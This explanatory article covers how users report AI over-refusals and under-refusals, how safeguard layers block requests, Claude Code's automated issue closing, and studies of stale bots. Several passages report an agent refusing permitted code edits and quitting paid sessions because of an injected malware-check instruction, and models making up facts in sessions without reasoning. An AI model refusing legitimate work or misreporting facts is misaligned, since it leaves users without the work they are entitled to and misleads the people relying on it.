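# Public issue trackers and other channels for reporting AI safety behavior failures

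## How a wrong refusal or a wrong answer gets reported

Companies that build AI models publish usage policies, which set out what people may use the models for. They train the models to follow these policies and add filters, but the resulting systems still make two kinds of error. An over-refusal is a refusal, a block or a degraded answer to a request that the policy allows. An under-refusal is compliance with a request that the system should have refused under the policy. Users can report either error through issue trackers (public lists of problems with a piece of software, usually on the code-sharing site GitHub), user forums, ratings and comments inside the product, appeal forms, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting defined kinds of flaw.

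Some over-refusals are obvious. In *Claude opus 4.7*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a programmer described asking the model Claude Opus 4.7 to change a flag in a file from true to false and getting an error that cited the usage policy of Anthropic, the company behind Claude. An example of an under-refusal would be a model that agrees to write a text message in a bank's name to get the reader to type in a card number. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists attempts to create fraudulent content among the things Claude learns to recognize in training, so the answer is an error by Anthropic's own standard even if nobody loses money.

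Many complaints about refusals object to the policy itself rather than to a mistake in applying it. Anthropic (2026) distinguished the two in an email to a member of its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some safeguards for security workers whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Ransomware development stays blocked even for approved members, and complaining about the block won't change that. A block on work within the approved scope may be a false positive, meaning a filter flagged a harmless request as prohibited, and the email provides a form for reporting it.

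### Four places where a request can stop

A refusal may come from the model itself, because developers train it to turn down certain requests by rewarding some answers over others. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives stealing credentials as an example of what the company trains its models to refuse.

Safeguard classifiers are separate models that read requests or answers and flag those that look prohibited. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude, prompting or further training each one to detect one type of violation, and runs several at once during a conversation. When a classifier flags something, the product may block the answer or send the request to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes both outcomes: a request for a working software exploit may fall back to an older model, while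 an attempt to copy out the model's internal reasoning is blocked outright.

A third layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's own text. Anthropic can add to it automatically, for instance when a classifier flags possible spam generation. Text added without any such flag can also cause wrong refusals. In *Regression*, a thread on the programmers' discussion site Hacker News, a user of Anthropic's Managed Agents complained that every file the agent read came with an instruction to check it for malware. The agent found none but still took the instruction to mean that it must not edit the code, so it quit sessions that the user paid for.

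Last, the company can act against the account, with anything from a warning to a ban. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer can temporarily lose access to a model if suspicious activity exceeds a threshold. OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned if the customer's software gives each end user a distinct label, but otherwise the whole organization may lose access.

### The same short message from different layers

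Software that calls Claude directly gets a short code with every answer. A classifier block and a refusal by the model itself both return the code "refusal" (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). A second field can name the classifier that fired. But according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, that field is empty when a refusal fits no named category, and developers should treat an empty field as normal.

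People who use a finished product depend on the wording of an error message. The table draws on Anthropic's list of errors in its coding agent, Claude Code, and on two OpenAI pages, *Cybersecurity checks* and *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

| What the user sees | What may have acted | Where the documentation sends the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Usage Policy refusal | A policy check on the conversation; on outside cloud platforms, also the cybersecurity safeguard | Step back and rephrase; quote the request ID to support |
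| Claude Code: cybersecurity flag | The cybersecurity safeguard | The verification program for security work; the /feedback command for a false positive |
| Claude Code: output blocked by content filtering policy | A filter on the answer | Rephrase or step back |
| Claude Code: account on hold | Action against the account | A link to the details and an appeal |
| ChatGPT or Codex: missing content | An automated safety check | A narrower request; thumbs-down; Support after repeated blocks |
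| OpenAI API: the code cyber_policy | A flag on one request, or withdrawn access | Support |

Anthropic's messages have become more specific. Before version 2.1.235, Claude Code reported a suspended account as an expired login and told its owner to sign in again, which could not help. But a cybersecurity flag still produces the general Usage Policy message on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, the cloud platforms through which many companies access Claude. OpenAI's cyber_policy code is similarly ambiguous for customers under zero data retention, an arrangement in which OpenAI keeps no copy of their traffic. These customers can receive the code because of one suspicious request or because of a decision about the account.

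Even a user who identifies the right layer may blame the wrong text. Claude Code's policy check covers the full conversation, so a harmless new message usually sets off the refusal again, and closing and reopening the session does not clear it. Anthropic says the classifiers on Opus 5 and 5.5 also read memory, files and web search results, which the user never typed. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page, written for GPT-5.6, warned that after many risky-looking requests OpenAI might run extra checks on everything an account sent, whatever the subject. A user whose recipe question is delayed by such a check will naturally report that question, even though earlier requests led to the check.

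### Who sees a report, and what goes with it

Anyone can read a report on a public tracker, and other users with the same problem can add their own evidence. The reporter decides what to include, and few people will paste an employer's private code into a public page. Claude Code can open a partly filled-in GitHub issue for the user, but the issue is optional, and the conversation itself goes privately to Anthropic. Replies appear as public comments. A script may close the report as a duplicate or for inactivity.

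Forums are equally public and often quicker to answer, though the person answering may be unable to fix the fault. Cursor offers models from several companies, and its staff can only pass on what those companies return. Its forum template asks for a request ID, which lets the company find the request in its logs, and specifies that the user should have privacy settings off. In *How to turn this off?*, a user who had hit several blocks had copied the ID of only one, and staff had to ask what kind of project it was. In *Getting request violated model provider acceptance policy*, staff agreed that a blocked request for a word list was harmless, called it a false positive by Anthropic's classifier, and advised trying again. That was probably good advice for the user, but it doesn't help correct the classifier unless somebody also tells Anthropic. Reports that reach Anthropic this way can contain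 little detail. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a Cursor employee offered to forward a signal and asked for the project's general domain, without details.

In-product feedback goes only to the lab, and two options that look alike can send very different amounts of data. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes two such options in Claude Code. The /feedback command sends the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. The pop-up that asks how the session is going records only a rating, unless the user also agrees to share the transcript. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises a personal reply to this feedback. OpenAI also cautioned that a thumbs-down would not immediately lift checks on an account.

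In June 2026, Anthropic's developer account posted directions on which channel to use for which product, which a commenter quoted in the discussion *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. The post told Claude Code users to run /feedback, chat app users to click thumbs-down on the fallback, and developers with a blocked API request to file the safeguard appeal form. It linked to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. The current version of that page covers bans, warnings and organizations on hold, and its appeal form opens only after a login with the banned account. The page describes no form for a developer in good standing who had a single request wrongly blocked.

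Appeals are private and tied to an identified account, so the lab can look up the history without the user's help. The user is also asking for a decision, which can be slow (Anthropic's page apologizes for its response times) and can come without reasons. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread sergeykomlev started on OpenAI's forum, includes an appellant who had been told only that the decision stood. *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* describes another OpenAI user who could not tell from the warning which activity had prompted it, and so had little to put in an appeal beyond a general account of innocent work. Google users have the same difficulty. *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal* is a public forum post by a user who had filed the official form more than 72 hours earlier and then sent feedback from inside the product.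 The post gives two error codes and a list of things the user had not done.

Bug bounties are also private, at least until the lab agrees to publication. The reporter supplies the prompts and steps that reproduce the flaw, and normally learns whether the lab accepts the report, since payment depends on that decision. Anthropic runs a bounty for tests of its defenses. Such programs matter mostly for catching harmful answers that the model should have refused to give, because people who wanted those answers have little reason to complain.

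### One report, from filing to fix

In a hypothetical case, a developer who maintains a sports club's booking site asks Claude Code to lock accounts after three failed logins instead of five. To make the change, Claude Code reads the test folder, which contains a list of common passwords and a script that tries them on the site's own login page. A classifier flags the conversation as related to cybersecurity, and the work stops.

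The lab may lose most of what it could learn from this error within the next minute. The developer can go back and reword the request, apply for the verification program, or run /feedback, but only running /feedback would report the wrong flag to Anthropic. If she just rewords the request, nothing in the logs marks the flag as false. If she applies and Anthropic approves her, the block may lift for her while the classifier stays the same for every other booking site. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company aims to decide within seven business days. If she had reached Claude through Amazon Bedrock, /feedback would have saved an archive on her machine, which she could send to an account representative if she had one.

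Suppose she opens a GitHub issue instead, and writes that Claude refused to change a five to a three. Her report is true, but it omits the password list, because she doesn't know the list mattered. It also omits the request ID. OpenAI asks people who contact its support staff for the exact message, the model and product, the time with its time zone, the request ID and a redacted description of the task. Someone who has just lost half an hour to an error won't always have kept all that.

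Next, a person or a script triages the issue, reading it and attaching labels to sort it by validity, urgency and the team responsible. "Claude refused" sounds like a description of the model's trained behavior, so the issue may go to people who cannot see the classifier. Or it may look like many other complaints about refusals and get closed as a duplicate of one caused by a malfunctioning system prompt. Nobody would then learn about the password script, the one unusual feature of this case.

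If the issue stays open, an engineer has to match it to the logs, which requires the request ID and logs that haven't been deleted. Anthropic normally keeps data for 30 days for business customers of Claude Code, and under zero data retention there may be nothing to find. The same 30 days apply to consumers who do not let the company train on their data. Flagged consumer chats are kept longer: Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists up to two years for the text and up to seven for the classifier's scores. A mistaken flag therefore leaves a lasting record, but an under-refusal that no classifier caught is stored as an ordinary chat and may be deleted within a month, leaving the user's report as the only evidence.

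To find which layer caused the block, the engineer reruns the conversation with and without the password script and sees whether the flag goes away. A rerun needs the whole conversation and the files, which a GitHub issue seldom contains. One clean run is weak evidence, because Cursor's staff have observed that these blocks often vanish on a second try. The engineer also has to judge whether the policy allows the request, which it plainly does here. A script that tried the same passwords on somebody else's site would be harder to judge, and the report would have to make clear whose site it was.

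The fix depends on which layer caused the error. For a classifier, the lab can add conversations like this one to its examples of harmless requests and retrain, or raise the score required for a flag. Anthropic also weighs signs of how far it can trust the account. A higher threshold lets through more harmful requests as well as harmless ones, so a good, specific example helps the lab more than a general complaint that the filter is too strict. A system prompt instruction is quicker to change because someone can just rewrite it. Trained behavior takes the longest to fix. Anthropic can adjust the reward models, which score the model's answers during training, but users see the change only when they get a newly trained model. If an engineer misidentifies the layer, any of these changes can be made correctly and still leave the booking site blocked.

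The developer may never hear that anything changed, and then she cannot check that the fix works for her. The fix also may not last. Unless the lab keeps her conversation as a test and runs it against later versions, the same block can return with the next release, and somebody has to report it again. The Hacker News user with the malware instruction believed this had happened, writing that Anthropic had dealt with the problem once before, apparently only because of an earlier discussion on the same site.

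## Automatic closing in the Claude Code issue tracker

The developer in the example above would file her issue in Claude Code's public GitHub repository, which received about 2,000 new issues a week in March 2026. The tracker holds reports of wrong refusals alongside crash reports, feature requests and billing complaints. Anthropic has automated most of the sorting and keeps the scripts in the same repository, so anyone can read the rules for closing an issue.

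### From filing to closing

*Claude Code Issue Tracker* (GitHub user azkore, 2026) uses the repository's workflow files to trace how two Claude models process every new issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searches for similar issues and posts a comment listing any it finds. A script closes the issue three days later unless its author gives that comment a thumbs-down. Claude Opus 4.6 adds labels such as "bug", and its instructions forbid it to comment.

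Some labels start a countdown to automatic closing. The waiting times below come from Anthropic's settings file, except the one for duplicates. That one and the counts come from azkore.

| Label | What the automatic comment tells the author | Days until closing | Closed issues with this label, March 14, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| duplicate | Similar issues exist | 3 | 10,069 |
| invalid | The issue doesn't seem to be about Claude Code | 3 | 918 |
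| needs-repro | Anthropic couldn't reproduce the problem and wants the steps | 7 | 11 |
| needs-info | Anthropic wants the version, operating system and error messages or logs | 7 | 15 |
| stale | The issue has been inactive | 14 | 3,147 |
| autoclose | The issue will close automatically | 14 | 5,502 |

The two labels for requesting missing details appear on only 26 of almost 27,000 closed issues. Either the triage model rarely uses them or issue authors nearly always answer. The needs-info comment also doesn't prompt authors for a request ID.

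An issue that has none of the other labels can still be marked stale. Anthropic's closing script runs twice a day and labels open issues as stale after 14 days without activity. If 14 more days pass without a comment from a human, it closes them. The inactivity period is therefore 28 days in practice, not the 14 often reported, and anyone can extend it by commenting every few weeks. The script skips issues with ten or more thumbs-up, and it does not apply the stale label to assigned issues. Otherwise it does not check whether anyone at Anthropic has read the report, so it treats an issue whose author has lost interest the same as one whose author is still waiting for a first reply.

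The closing comment gives the reason, such as "inactive for too long", and invites the author to open a new issue. The script also sets the status to "not planned", so a bug that nobody examined gets the same status as a request that Anthropic considered and rejected. Seven days later, another script locks the thread against further comments.

A new issue starts without the old one's comments and thumbs-up reactions. As azkore noticed, the duplicate search can also match the new issue to the locked one and restart the three-day countdown to closing. A thumbs-down on the duplicate comment stops the countdown, but azkore found that Anthropic did not explain this prominently.

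Other projects wait longer. GitHub's *Closing inactive issues*, a tutorial for maintainers, uses 30 days of inactivity plus 14 as its example. Zed, a code editor, waits 90 days before its warning, and it promises in its closing message to reopen the issue if the author comments with a version that still has the bug. Reopening the issue keeps the evidence in one place, which seems to me more important than the longer wait.

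Anthropic has relaxed its rules at least twice, both times in February 2026. Its notes on the changes acknowledge that, until then, users saw a label appear on their issues without explanation and got a closing comment days later. The script also closed issues even when users had replied to the stale warning, because it only checked the date of the label. Anthropic added explanatory comments, made human replies stop the countdown, and extended the ten-thumbs-up exemption from feature requests to all issues. This section describes the rules in force in spring 2026.

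### What the March count measured

The best-known figures come from a news item, *Claude Code's 32K Issue Tracker Tells a Story Anthropic Probably Doesn't Love*. It reported about 32,000 issues in 13 months. About 26,000 of these had closed, including 9,990 as duplicates and 3,092 as stale. According to the item, a person may have handled the remaining 51% of closures.

That conclusion is too generous. The item drew on azkore's analysis, whose revised version has slightly higher counts (26,792 closed issues, with the duplicate and stale figures in the table above) and estimates that bots closed 49% to 71% of them. The low estimate includes only issues labeled duplicate or stale. The high estimate adds those labeled "autoclose" or "invalid" and subtracts about 604 issues with more than one label. Spot checks suggested that bots apply the autoclose label and close those issues without human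 help, so azkore thought the true share was probably nearer the top of the range.

azkore disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 gathered the data and wrote the analysis at azkore's request. The analysis counted labels, which show why an issue probably closed but not who closed it. Finding out who closed each issue would have required looking up the history of all 26,792 issues, which GitHub's limits don't allow in one session. The analysis also could not account for Anthropic's internal bug lists or any fix that Anthropic shipped without mentioning the issue.

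Even at the high estimate, about 7,800 closures didn't come from bots. Some of those will be fixes, and in others the reporter will have found a typo in their own settings or given up. Automatically closing a true duplicate loses little if the original stays open. The count shows how much of the closing is automatic, but not how often it is wrong. Zed's developers set out to measure that for their own duplicate bot by adding a script that runs whenever an issue closes, in a change called *Add duplicate bot effectiveness tracking (w/github project)*.

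The Claude Code tracker has since roughly tripled. An issue filed on October 30, 2026 has the number 106167. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code) in one series, but few of the numbers here belong to pull requests. The listing *anthropics/claude-code* showed 22 from outside contributors in a month that autumn. On March 29, *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo* (mthwsjc_, 2026) linked to issue 40710. The tracker therefore added about 65,000 numbers in seven months, or 2,100 a week. That is close to the March rate, although the repository's stars (GitHub's public bookmarks) roughly doubled over about the same time, from 77,748 to 153,000.

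### The case for automation

Reading two thousand issues a week, at five minutes each, would occupy four people full time before anybody had reproduced or fixed a bug. The web framework Next.js receives an average of 36 new reports a week and had still accumulated 3,109 open reports by January 2025. In *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month*, Hernanz (2026) explained that handling one report can involve reproducing the bug, testing it on several versions and searching years of code changes.

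Coding agents have also made reports longer without always making them better. Willison (2026) quoted the programmer Armin Ronacher, who complained that people filing issues against the coding agent Pi run a real observation through an AI model, which returns confident guesses about the cause and often points to the wrong code. He would rather have the command, the expected result, the actual result and the exact error. Such a report is quick to check, and maintainers could use a triage model to request any missing part.

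Popular reports can be wrong too. In issue 40710, a user claimed that Claude Code was discarding users' uncommitted work by resetting their projects every ten minutes. The issue reached Hacker News late in the evening, and a little over three hours later a commenter called Jarred replied that he had investigated and that Claude Code contained no code that did this. He thought the user had most likely asked Claude to schedule the reset. The investigation took up part of someone's night, and any tracker of this size needs a way to avoid repeating that work 2,000 times a week.

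None of this explains why a well-documented report should close unanswered, and that is what the critics mostly object to.

### Issue 30407 and the vanishing session names

Issue 30407 was a complaint about automatic closing. "Your bot apparently closes everything with no oversight and no recourse," wrote the user who filed it, according to *Claude Code's Auto-Close Policy* (2026), an AI-generated article from gentic.news. The issue was labeled "question", got little discussion, and closed automatically with the usual invitation to open a new one. The user had already objected to that advice because refiling meant copying the old report field by field.

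The article recommended setting a reminder for day ten and posting a comment saying that the problem still exists. That works under the rules, but it favors persistent authors, who don't necessarily have the most serious bugs. Someone who reworded a harmless request after Claude blocked it once, then moved on, has no reason to come back every few weeks.

In the second case, users' persistence didn't help. Claude Code lets users name a session with the command /rename and find it again with /resume. Starting on January 8, 2026, users reported that the names kept disappearing from the /resume list. The program stores the name as a line in the session's log file, but to save time, the list reads only the last 16 to 64 kilobytes of that file, depending on the version. A few more exchanges push the line out of that range. Users found the cause by taking apart the released program and proposed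 several repairs, such as writing the name again at every save or keeping it in a small separate file.

azkore counted 12 issues about this family of bugs, with more than 70 comments, and no reply from known Anthropic staff on any of them. By March 14, seven of the 12 had closed, four as duplicates and one as stale. The seven included the issue with the first detailed diagnosis, from February 6, and another that set out three causes. The bug was still there.

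Someone at Anthropic may have known about the bug despite the silence on the tracker. One user reported on February 23 that version 2.1.53 had fixed the names and that version 2.1.55, released about three hours later, had broken them again. The release notes for the later version listed only a Windows fix. An engineer may have fixed the bug and then undone the fix without telling the people who had diagnosed it, or both changes may have been accidental. On a related issue about lost session history, which had 45 thumbs-up, an Anthropic engineer replied that he would raise the reports with the team, but azkore found no public follow-up.

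Claude may also read reports that no person answers. In a conversation that Fortune (2026) covered in June, Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, described Claude scanning GitHub issues, Twitter and Slack for ideas and proposing code changes. If that works well, a closed issue can still lead to a fix, but the person who filed it has no way of knowing this and cannot correct Claude if it misunderstood the report.

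The renaming bug should have been easy for a tracker to handle, because anyone could reproduce it and users had located it in the code. People who report a mistaken safety block can rarely do either, because the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and its blocks are intermittent.

### The AMD director's report

On April 2, 2026, an account named StellarAccident filed issue 42796, which described Claude Code as unusable for complex engineering since its February updates. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified the account's owner as Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. The report covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as reading or editing a file), according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Its main finding, as summarized in Fortune's *Anthropic is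 facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), was that Claude used to read several files before changing anything but now edited sooner, made more mistakes and needed more correction. Claude also wrote this report, using the logs of its own sessions.

The issue reached Hacker News the following Monday, in a thread titled *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. Cherny replied about four hours later, both on GitHub and in the thread. A weekend fell between the filing and the thread, so the earlier delay proves little. Still, authors in the renaming cluster had waited two months for a lesser response.

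His answer disputed part of the analysis. Posting as bcherny, he explained that one of the February changes only hid Claude's reasoning, so anyone studying saved transcripts might conclude that the reasoning had stopped. He also confirmed that since February Claude had decided for itself how long to think, and that since early March the default effort had been medium. Users who wanted more thinking could raise the effort setting.

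Some users had already done that and posted the IDs of sessions they had submitted through the private feedback command. Cherny read five of the transcripts and, about five hours after his first answer, reported that these sessions had used high effort throughout, so the default could not be the cause. In the turns where Claude had made up facts, it had done no reasoning. He suggested a setting that forces a fixed amount of reasoning and passed the matter to the model team. One user tried the setting and soon posted more bad sessions.

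By then the GitHub issue was closed. A commenter asked why Cherny didn't acknowledge the new finding on GitHub, since few Claude Code users would see a reply on Hacker News. Another pointed out that the new data had arrived after the first answer. That is a fair defense of Cherny, but also a good reason to leave issues open for more than a few hours.

Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7, the day after the thread. On April 23 it published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the decline to three changes:

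- The lower default effort, in place from March 4 to April 7.
- A bug, introduced on March 26 and fixed on April 10. After a session had been idle for an hour, Claude Code was supposed to discard old reasoning once, but it went on doing so at every turn.
- A system prompt instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words, added on April 16 and withdrawn on April 20 after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in quality.

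The list doesn't include the turns without reasoning that Cherny had found, at least not under that description.

Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, but had trouble telling them apart from normal variation in user feedback. Its own tests and daily use did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the reasoning bug. It said that users who ran /feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples online had made the fixes possible.

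I would credit both publicity and private transcripts. Publicity got the head of the product to answer within an afternoon, and the transcripts then showed him that his first answer was incomplete. Publicity alone achieved less. When Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported the complaints on April 16, Anthropic answered its questions by pointing to a March 6 post about how to change the effort setting. By then, Anthropic had already reversed that default and fixed the reasoning bug. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Dave Kennedy, the head of the security firm TrustedSec, was glad of the eventual explanation but called the month's wait "crummy".

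### The billing bug that support could not pass on

Reports of a billing error that spring stalled in both the tracker and customer support. If the text "HERMES.md" appeared in a project's recent change history, Claude Code charged a subscriber's requests as extra usage instead of counting them against the subscription. *A Filename in Your Git History Silently Hijacks Your Claude Billing* reports that 42 of the 45 reactions to the GitHub issue were negative and that Anthropic closed it. Anthropic does not let subscribers run outside AI agents such as Hermes on their plans, and its detector had mistaken the filename for the agent. The mistake resembles the one over the booking site's password list, although this case involved a billing rule.

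Support told an affected customer that it could not compensate anyone for technical errors that led to incorrect billing. After the case reached Hacker News, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team who posts there as trq_, promised everyone affected a full refund and credits worth a month's subscription. He admitted that the support process "wasn't set up to route a complex bug like this to engineering" and expected improving it to take some time.

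Several users replied that the bug was not complex. If they are right, the admission is more worrying, because a wrong safety block is usually harder to diagnose than a wrong charge, which shows up on an invoice.

Users also learned from the refunds to take their complaints to Hacker News. In the same discussion, a user called sroussey linked to issue 54497 and wrote that Claude Code failed even when he typed "hello". Another user advised him to start a separate Hacker News post, since that was what got Anthropic to act. He replied that he had already tried that and got no feedback.

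## What studies of bug trackers found about closing reports

The session-name bug shows that a report with a correct diagnosis can be closed while the fault remains, but not how often that happens. Software researchers have studied parts of this question since at least 2008, mostly in projects unrelated to AI. They have measured what changes after a project installs a stale bot (a script that closes reports, like Claude Code's), how much information duplicate reports add to the originals, and how well language models sort reports.

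### A stale bot in 20 projects

Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development*, examined pull requests, rather than issues, in 20 large open-source projects during the year before and the year after each adopted GitHub's stale bot. They estimated the trend before adoption, assumed it would have continued without the bot, and compared the year after adoption with that projection.

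In the first month, the projects closed 15% more pull requests than projected because the bot was clearing out old ones. Over the full year, they closed 10% fewer than projected and accepted 24% fewer. Accepted pull requests got their first review 21% sooner, which is consistent with the hope that a shorter list helps maintainers concentrate. The amount of discussion did not change. The number of monthly contributors grew more slowly than before and was 14% below the projection.

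Khatoonabadi and colleagues do not claim that the bot caused all this, and they had no comparison group of projects without one. One project had changed its automated testing less than a month before adopting the bot. Maintainers may also install a bot just when they can no longer keep up, in which case contributions might have slowed anyway.

The data on which pull requests the bot touched seem more informative. In all 20 projects, these pull requests came from people who had submitted fewer earlier pull requests than other authors. In 13 projects they had waited longer for a first response, and in 14 their authors had made more changes after submitting. Many of these authors were probably newcomers who had done further work and were waiting for a maintainer, although the study did not record who was expected to act next.

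Projects with longer backlogs did not use the bot more heavily. The package collection Nixpkgs had 2,054 open pull requests when it adopted the bot and did not let it close any. Solana, a blockchain project, had 27, and the bot closed about 30% of its open pull requests in an average month.

A pull request goes out of date as the surrounding code changes, but a bug report stays accurate until somebody fixes the bug. Someone whose pull request is closed also still has the code, while a bug report helps other users only if they can find it. The 14% figure for pull requests is therefore weak evidence of how many people would stop reporting bugs. The bot treats both the same way, though, counting only days without activity.

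Many projects also apply the same stale-bot settings to issues and pull requests. Wessel, Steinmacher and colleagues, in *Should I Stale or Should I Close?*, read the settings of 765 projects and found that 671 used the bot on both. They concluded that projects generally exempt bug reports, but their numbers support this only for projects with separate settings for issues, where 106 projects, or about two-thirds, exempted the label "bug". In the much larger group with shared settings, only 104 projects, or 17.6%, exempted it. Overall, only about 28% of the projects that used the bot on issues protected bug reports from it.

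### What duplicates add

Closing a duplicate seems safer than closing an inactive issue, since another report of the same bug stays open. In *Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful... Really?*, Bettenburg, Premraj and colleagues (2008) tested how much information a project loses by closing duplicates. In the tracker for Eclipse, a programming tool, developers had picked 16,511 main reports and marked 27,838 others as duplicates of them. The researchers counted the details in each main report, first alone and then with its duplicates merged in.

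| Average per main report | Main report alone | With duplicates merged |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems named | 1.000 | 1.631 |
| Software versions named | 0.927 | 1.413 |
| Different screenshots | 0.138 | 0.281 |
| Different crash traces | 0.244 | 0.525 |
| Different files with a proposed repair | 1.061 | 1.124 |

A crash trace lists the functions that were running when the program failed, so a new one gives developers another clue to where the fault is. Merging more than doubled the number of different traces, adding about one for every six duplicates.

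Bettenburg and colleagues then trained two standard text classifiers to predict which developer should fix a bug. When trained only on main reports, the better one placed the right developer among its top five guesses for 50.8% of reports. Adding duplicates to the training data raised this to 56.0%. The accuracy of its first guess rose only from 23.2% to 25.5%.

They did not measure whether developers who read the duplicates fixed bugs any faster, and they acknowledged that extra details can distract. In *Are duplicates really harmful?*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2023) agreed that duplicates help developers locate and fix faults, but said that reading them all is time-consuming and studied automatic summaries instead. Some duplicates are also worthless, such as the 521 in the Eclipse data that probably came from users clicking the submit button twice.

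Other duplicate reports came from people who were tired of waiting. One user refiled a bug more than eight months after the main report and said he had raised it several times. Bettenburg and colleagues recommended merging duplicates into the main report and letting users easily renew an old report by confirming that the latest version still has the bug. Users of Claude Code's tracker are instead instructed to open a new issue.

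The number of duplicates is also informative, but according to Shape of Code's *Extracting information from duplicate fault reports* (2025), researchers who publish fault data rarely record it. Such counts could in principle help estimate how many undiscovered faults remain, though this is difficult because developers keep fixing old faults and adding new ones.

### How accurately language models sort reports

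Older results on automatic detection are a poor guide to how well it identifies duplicate reports. When *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (2022) retested three leading techniques, the age of the reports and the choice of tracker made a large difference to the scores in all but one comparison.

Siavash, Boult and Moin (2026), in *TianoForge*, tested ten language models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 75 bug reports for EDK II, a firmware project. They told the models to call two reports duplicates only if they had the same root cause, not just a similar topic, and to answer "not a duplicate" when in doubt. The reports included two confirmed pairs of duplicates, and nearly every model found one on average. The models differed more in their false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised none. GPT-4o, when it also saw examples of past duplicates, wrongly flagged about 24% of the other reports, so over 90%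 of its flags were mistakes.

Two duplicate pairs are far too few for a reliable error rate. The detection rate is probably also too high, because Siavash and colleagues found the pairs by checking what the models had flagged, so they would not have counted a duplicate that every model missed. The models did worse on invalid reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught one of four, and the others caught none.

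Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *IssueLighter* with an agent that judges whether a report is valid by running commands as well as reading the text. It judged 96.2% of 520 reports from three Python projects correctly. An earlier study that gave a language model only the text and a few examples had reached 73%, though on reports about different software. The 96.2% may be slightly too high, because Ran and colleagues drew up the agent's list of reasons for invalidity from the same reports. They also left out duplicates and any report that had received no response, the kind a stale bot is most likely to close.

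Even at an error rate of 3.8%, a tracker that receives 2,000 reports a week would get about 76 wrong verdicts. Tired humans may still do worse. Ran and colleagues used the agent's reasoning to challenge maintainers' decisions in four disputed cases, and the maintainers accepted all four challenges. If an agent explains its verdict and shows the commands it ran, the reporter can at least dispute them, whereas a similarity search gives only a link to another issue.

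### The argument over stale bots

Maintainers disagree about stale bots partly because they disagree about what an open issue is for. In *GitHub stale bot considered harmful*, DeVault (2021) described it as a place where users collect details and workarounds until somebody writes a fix, even if that takes years. He argued that a maintainer without time can ignore it. (DeVault disclosed that he worked for a competitor of GitHub.) The Eclipse figures support his view, since later reporters supplied details that the main report lacked. But his own practice is stricter than his argument suggests. On SourceHut, the competing service, he asks users to discuss a problem on a mailing list and to file a ticket only after someone has confirmed it.

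Geerling (2020), a maintainer, wrote in *Enabling a stale issue bot on my GitHub repositories* that he had more than 1,500 open issues across 194 repositories and worked through them on nights and weekends. Sometimes he spent half an hour on a thorough answer and never heard from the issue's author again. He stressed that closing an issue was not a judgment of its value. The *Stale bot FAQ* of the diagram editor draw.io similarly states that the bot does not determine whether an issue is valid.

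Those explanations are honest, but they support the critics' main complaint, because anyone who searches the tracker sees a closed issue and has to guess why. A commenter under Geerling's post added that bots, unlike users, don't give up, so only the most frustrated people keep an issue open. In *GitHub issues being closed as "stale" after a period of inactivity*, a user of the web framework Rails objected to having to comment every three months on a bug that he had documented with a minimal example and someone else had reproduced.

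AI has changed maintainers' workload. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, analyzed 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects and found that the share with signs of AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated reproducers (code or steps meant to trigger the bug), compared with 5.1% of the others. But among the AI-involved reports that maintainers ruled on, the share judged valid rose by about five percentage points per quarter. If that continues, closing reports unread will mean missing more real bugs.

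Khatoonabadi and colleagues' results partly support both sides. The faster first reviews support Geerling's view, while the slower growth in contributors and the long waits before the bot acted support the Rails user's. Nixpkgs shows that a project can operate with a large backlog. None of these studies measured how often a bot closed a valid report of an unfixed bug, a figure that would settle most of the argument.

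Several projects have looked for a compromise. According to a participant in *Decision needed*, a thread on the Python developers' forum, the project rejected automatic closing but kept the bot and its "stale" label. Another participant defended closing an issue when the reporter had not supplied the details needed to reproduce it. *Automatically marking stale PRs as such*, a discussion among developers of the web framework Django, includes a proposal for a human to read the pull request, write a summary and set the label, and for the bot to close it only after another 30 days of silence. *StaleBots are fine, NudgeBots are better* describes Joshi's bot for the build tool Pants, which had 1,100 open tickets. The bot asks whoever opened an old issue for an update and never closes anything.

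Closing only reports that are waiting for a reply from the reporter seems the best of these rules. It would have spared the Rails user, and it still deals with the authors who stopped responding to Geerling. However, nobody has tested it in a controlled way, and it takes more work than a timer because somebody has to read each report before asking a question about it. In *This action closes issues where a maintainer or contributor has not responded*, a fellow user gave StingyJack another defense of the timer, which was that some problems resolve themselves before a maintainer looks, and a reporter who still has the problem can say so.

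### Why safety failures fit the usual categories badly

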